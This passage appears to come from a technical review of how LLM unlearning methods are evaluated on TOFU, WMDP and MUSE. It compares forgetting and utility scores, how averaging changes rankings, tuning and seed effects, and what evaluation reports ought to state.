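| NPO+GD | 0.5648 | 0.7668 | 0.6658 | 0.650 |
| GA+KL | 0.0000 | 0.9020 | 0.4510 | 0 |
| IDK+GD | 0.0576 | 0.7603 | 0.4090 | 0.107 |
| DPO+GD | 0.0000 | 0.8041 | 0.4021 | 0 |

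Zhang and colleagues rank methods by the arithmetic mean, which puts GA+KL above IDK+GD even though GA+KL has no measured utility left. The harmonic mean reverses the order and shows that both models are close to useless, which is hard to see from an arithmetic mean above 0.4.

TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so a single zero among them makes the whole score zero. When utility is zero, the evaluator should check which of the nine scores caused it.

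Results for different forget set sizes also belong in separate columns.

| Method | Utility, 2 authors | Utility, 10 authors | Utility, 20 authors | Forgetting, 2 authors | Forgetting, 10 authors | Forgetting, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO+GD | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.534 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| GA+GD | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.559 | 0.591 | 0.877 | 0.935 |
| HGU | 0.793 | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.783 | 0.832 | 0.892 |

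With two authors to forget, DPO+GD has higher utility than GA+GD. With ten, its utility falls to zero while its forgetting score rises by more than half. The arithmetic mean of the two scores drops only from 0.645 to 0.412, which hides the total loss of utility. GA+GD's utility is also zero with ten authors, but it is 0.559 with twenty. Forgetting more authors should not be easier, so an unlucky run or poorly chosen settings probably caused the zero.

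### Which forgetting scores hold up

An average is useful only if the scores in it are good measures. *OpenUnlearning* compares 12 scores that measure the knowledge remaining after unlearning, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors.

The first test was whether a score can distinguish models trained on the facts to be forgotten from models that were not. The researchers trained 60 models, half of them on those facts, presented as the original questions and answers, rewordings or biographies. The other half were trained on the retained authors, and some of these models were also trained on wrong answers to the forget questions or on biographies of celebrities. Faithfulness is the share of pairs, one model from each half, in which the model trained on the facts gets the higher score.

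The second test was whether a good result survives changes to the model. It started from about 400 models that had been through one of eight unlearning methods. The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, as well as those that the score being tested did not rate as unlearned. They then compressed models to 4 bits per parameter or trained them once through the forget set. With $m$ as the score for remaining knowledge and $\Delta$ as its change during the further training, the two measures are

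$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},1\right),\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retain-only}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},1\right)$$

If further training raises the score by 0.6 for the unlearned model and by 0.3 for the retain-only model, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model's score rises twice as much as that of a model never trained on the facts, so the unlearned model still had some knowledge that the original score didn't measure.

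| Score | Faithfulness | Compression ($Q$) | Further training ($R$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
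| Membership attack, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership attack, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership attack, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership attack, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranked first. It measures how little of the correct answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly. If the model needs three tokens of a twelve-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation ranked second, and is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before them.

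The overall column is a harmonic mean, which also hides differences between the scores it combines. The truth ratio best separated the two groups of models but did poorly after further training. Three of the four membership attacks separated the groups nearly as well, but compression often changed their results. An evaluator who relies on a membership attack should therefore repeat it on a compressed copy of the model.

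The comparison covers one small model and one dataset of short invented facts. It offers little guidance on harmful requests, which have no single correct answer to compare with.

Low scores can mislead even on TOFU. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO which language an invented author writes in. It correctly answered, "She mainly writes in English." But because the reference answer was a longer sentence, the model's answer had a ROUGE-L of only 0.20, and the probability of the reference answer was 0.06. A gradient ascent model that repeated the word "always" scored zero on both measures, which would count as perfect forgetting.

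### How the choice of scores changes the ranking

*OpenUnlearning* also ranks eight unlearning methods on the same TOFU task. The forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorisation, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. A higher score means that the model remembers less. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership attacks match those for the retain-only model. The arithmetic means below are calculated from the published scores.

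| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
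| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| IDK | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference comes last by the harmonic mean, second by the arithmetic mean and first when the harmonic mean leaves out privacy. In that last ranking, the retain-only model would come seventh, behind six unlearned models, although it is the one they are supposed to match. The fault lies in treating more forgetting as always better. (The paper repeats 0.58 for the retain-only model in the ranking without privacy, but its two remaining scores give 0.47.)

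Li and colleagues used the same code framework, task and model, and ranked methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. SimNPO came last of the five existing methods they tested. Gradient difference scored 0.52, mainly because its forgetting score was 0.49 instead of 0.97. Their version evidently used gentler settings, so the two papers in effect tested different models under the same name. Rankings vary even more across datasets. RMU narrowly led in ConceptGuard, while in Fan and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods, those that lower the probability of the forget text generally forgot the most.

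An evaluator can narrow the field without averaging scores by discarding every method that another method beats on both utility and forgetting. In the TOFU results for HGU with 20 authors, HGU beats eight of its ten competitors on both scores and GA+GD beats GA+KL, so only HGU and GA+GD remain. A minimum utility of 0.60, set before the test, would then select HGU. This procedure still assumes that more forgetting is better, which an evaluator could confirm only by comparing against the score of a model trained on just the retained data.

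### Tuning, stopping rules and seeds

Most unlearning papers report the best of several runs, and that score is partly luck. Suppose a method's settings are all equally good and its scores vary only through random error. The best of 8 runs will on average be 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 65 about 2.3. A method tuned with more runs will therefore tend to have a higher reported score even if it is no better.

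Zhang and colleagues gave HGU fewer tuning trials (eight) than its main competitors (10 to 12), but the count probably leaves out earlier experiments with HGU's sparsity and penalty settings on TOFU and WMDP. In *EvoMU*, a language model wrote loss functions, and an automatic search tested 65 per run and ranked them by the arithmetic mean of utility and forgetting. The loss chosen on TOFU also worked fairly well on WMDP, so its success was not just luck. On MUSE News, however, it left a PrivLeak of −99.8%, about the same as a model that has forgotten nothing. Evaluators should therefore state whether the developers tuned a method separately for each dataset.

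The rule for choosing a run matters as much as the number of runs. *OpenUnlearning* allowed 27 trials per method, although the listed settings give only 20 combinations for gradient difference and 24 for SimNPO. It chose the run with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. It left privacy out of this choice because a developer would not normally have the retain-only model needed for the privacy score, but it included privacy in the final ranking. For gradient difference, this rule selected a model that had forgotten far too much, and a run with milder unlearning might have ranked much higher.

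Doshi and Cooper Stickland stated their full stopping rule, which was to accept the first saved model with less than 20% accuracy on the forgotten subject, more than 50% on MMLU and more than 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Finding one took about ten runs for each combination of method, model and dataset. Such a rule tends to select models that barely pass. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn WMDP from a Llama model, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench rating from 8.07 to 5.17. The 20% limit is below the 25% expected from guessing, so a model can meet it by leaving questions unanswered.

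They also found that performance varied greatly between saved models from runs with the same settings. They saved RMU models every 50 steps and gradient ascent models every 500, and note that saving more often might have changed their results.

Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much of a lead could be due to chance. With three seeds per method and the same standard deviation $s$ for both, the difference between their mean scores should exceed about $2.3s$ to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies this threshold to HGU's lead over RapidUn. Zhang and colleagues give standard deviations only for HGU, so the calculation assumes that RapidUn varies as much.

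| Test | HGU's lead | Standard deviation | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors, arithmetic mean | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| WMDP, mean of three subjects | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmful rate | 0.7 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

HGU clearly leads on TOFU, but its lead on WMDP is not clear, and the result for the harmful rate is borderline. Varying the seed measures only the variation between runs, not the additional error from the limited number of test prompts.

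### Who ran the competing methods

Developers know their own method best and have little reason to spend as much effort on the methods they compare it with. The next table shows how much results for RMU and NPO on Zephyr vary between papers. Part of the variation arises because the versions of NPO use different retain terms and because Wang and colleagues focused their MMLU test on subjects close to the forgotten ones.

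| Results from | RMU, biosecurity | RMU, MMLU | NPO, biosecurity | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 29.9% | 57.1% | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 40.9% | 42.4% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 29% | 55% | 27% | 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30.4% | 56.1% | 32.7% | 55.0% |

A new method that scored 35% on biosecurity and 50% on MMLU would beat RMU's results on both tests in one of these papers and lose on both in the other three.

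Copying results from earlier papers avoids weak reruns but can mix results from different set-ups. Zhang and colleagues copy some earlier results. With 20 authors to forget, IDK+GD has a utility of 0.058 in their main TOFU table but 0.505 in their table for mixed prompts. They do not explain the gap, which may come from different settings or a different definition of utility. With two authors to forget, the competitors' figures in the mixed-prompt table match those from Jeung and colleagues to two decimals. However, Zhang and colleagues omit MP-IDK, the best method in that earlier study, from the table. On the same three scores, MP-IDK's harmonic mean would be 0.63, ahead of HGU's 0.55.

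The HGU results are also unusually orderly. The nine methods in the WMDP table rank in the same order in every column, as do the seven in the harmful-prompt table. HGU, RapidUn and the pruning method LLM-Eraser all score within the range expected from guessing on WMDP, yet they rank in the same order in all three subjects. Three models that only guessed would do that about one time in 36. An independent rerun would help, but Zhang and colleagues have not released their code.

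### What an evaluation report must state

- The claim under test, the datasets and number of prompts, and whether the same unlearned model took every test.
- The direction and target of each score, with results for the original model, the model fine-tuned only on retained data and, where possible, a retain-only model.
- For harmful prompts, the judge's version, instructions, cutoff and error rates, and the shares of harmful, readable harmless and broken answers.
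- Benign results by subject and type of prompt, including close neighbours of the forgotten content.
- The recovery tests, with the same attacks on a control model.
- The number of tuning runs per method, the settings tried, the data used to choose between them, the stopping rule and how often the developers saved the model.
- The number of seeds and an interval for every method, including the competitors.
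- The source of each competitor's results, and the reason for leaving out any strong method.
- The formula, scaling and weights behind any combined score, printed after the separate results, and whether the ranking changes under another reasonable formula.
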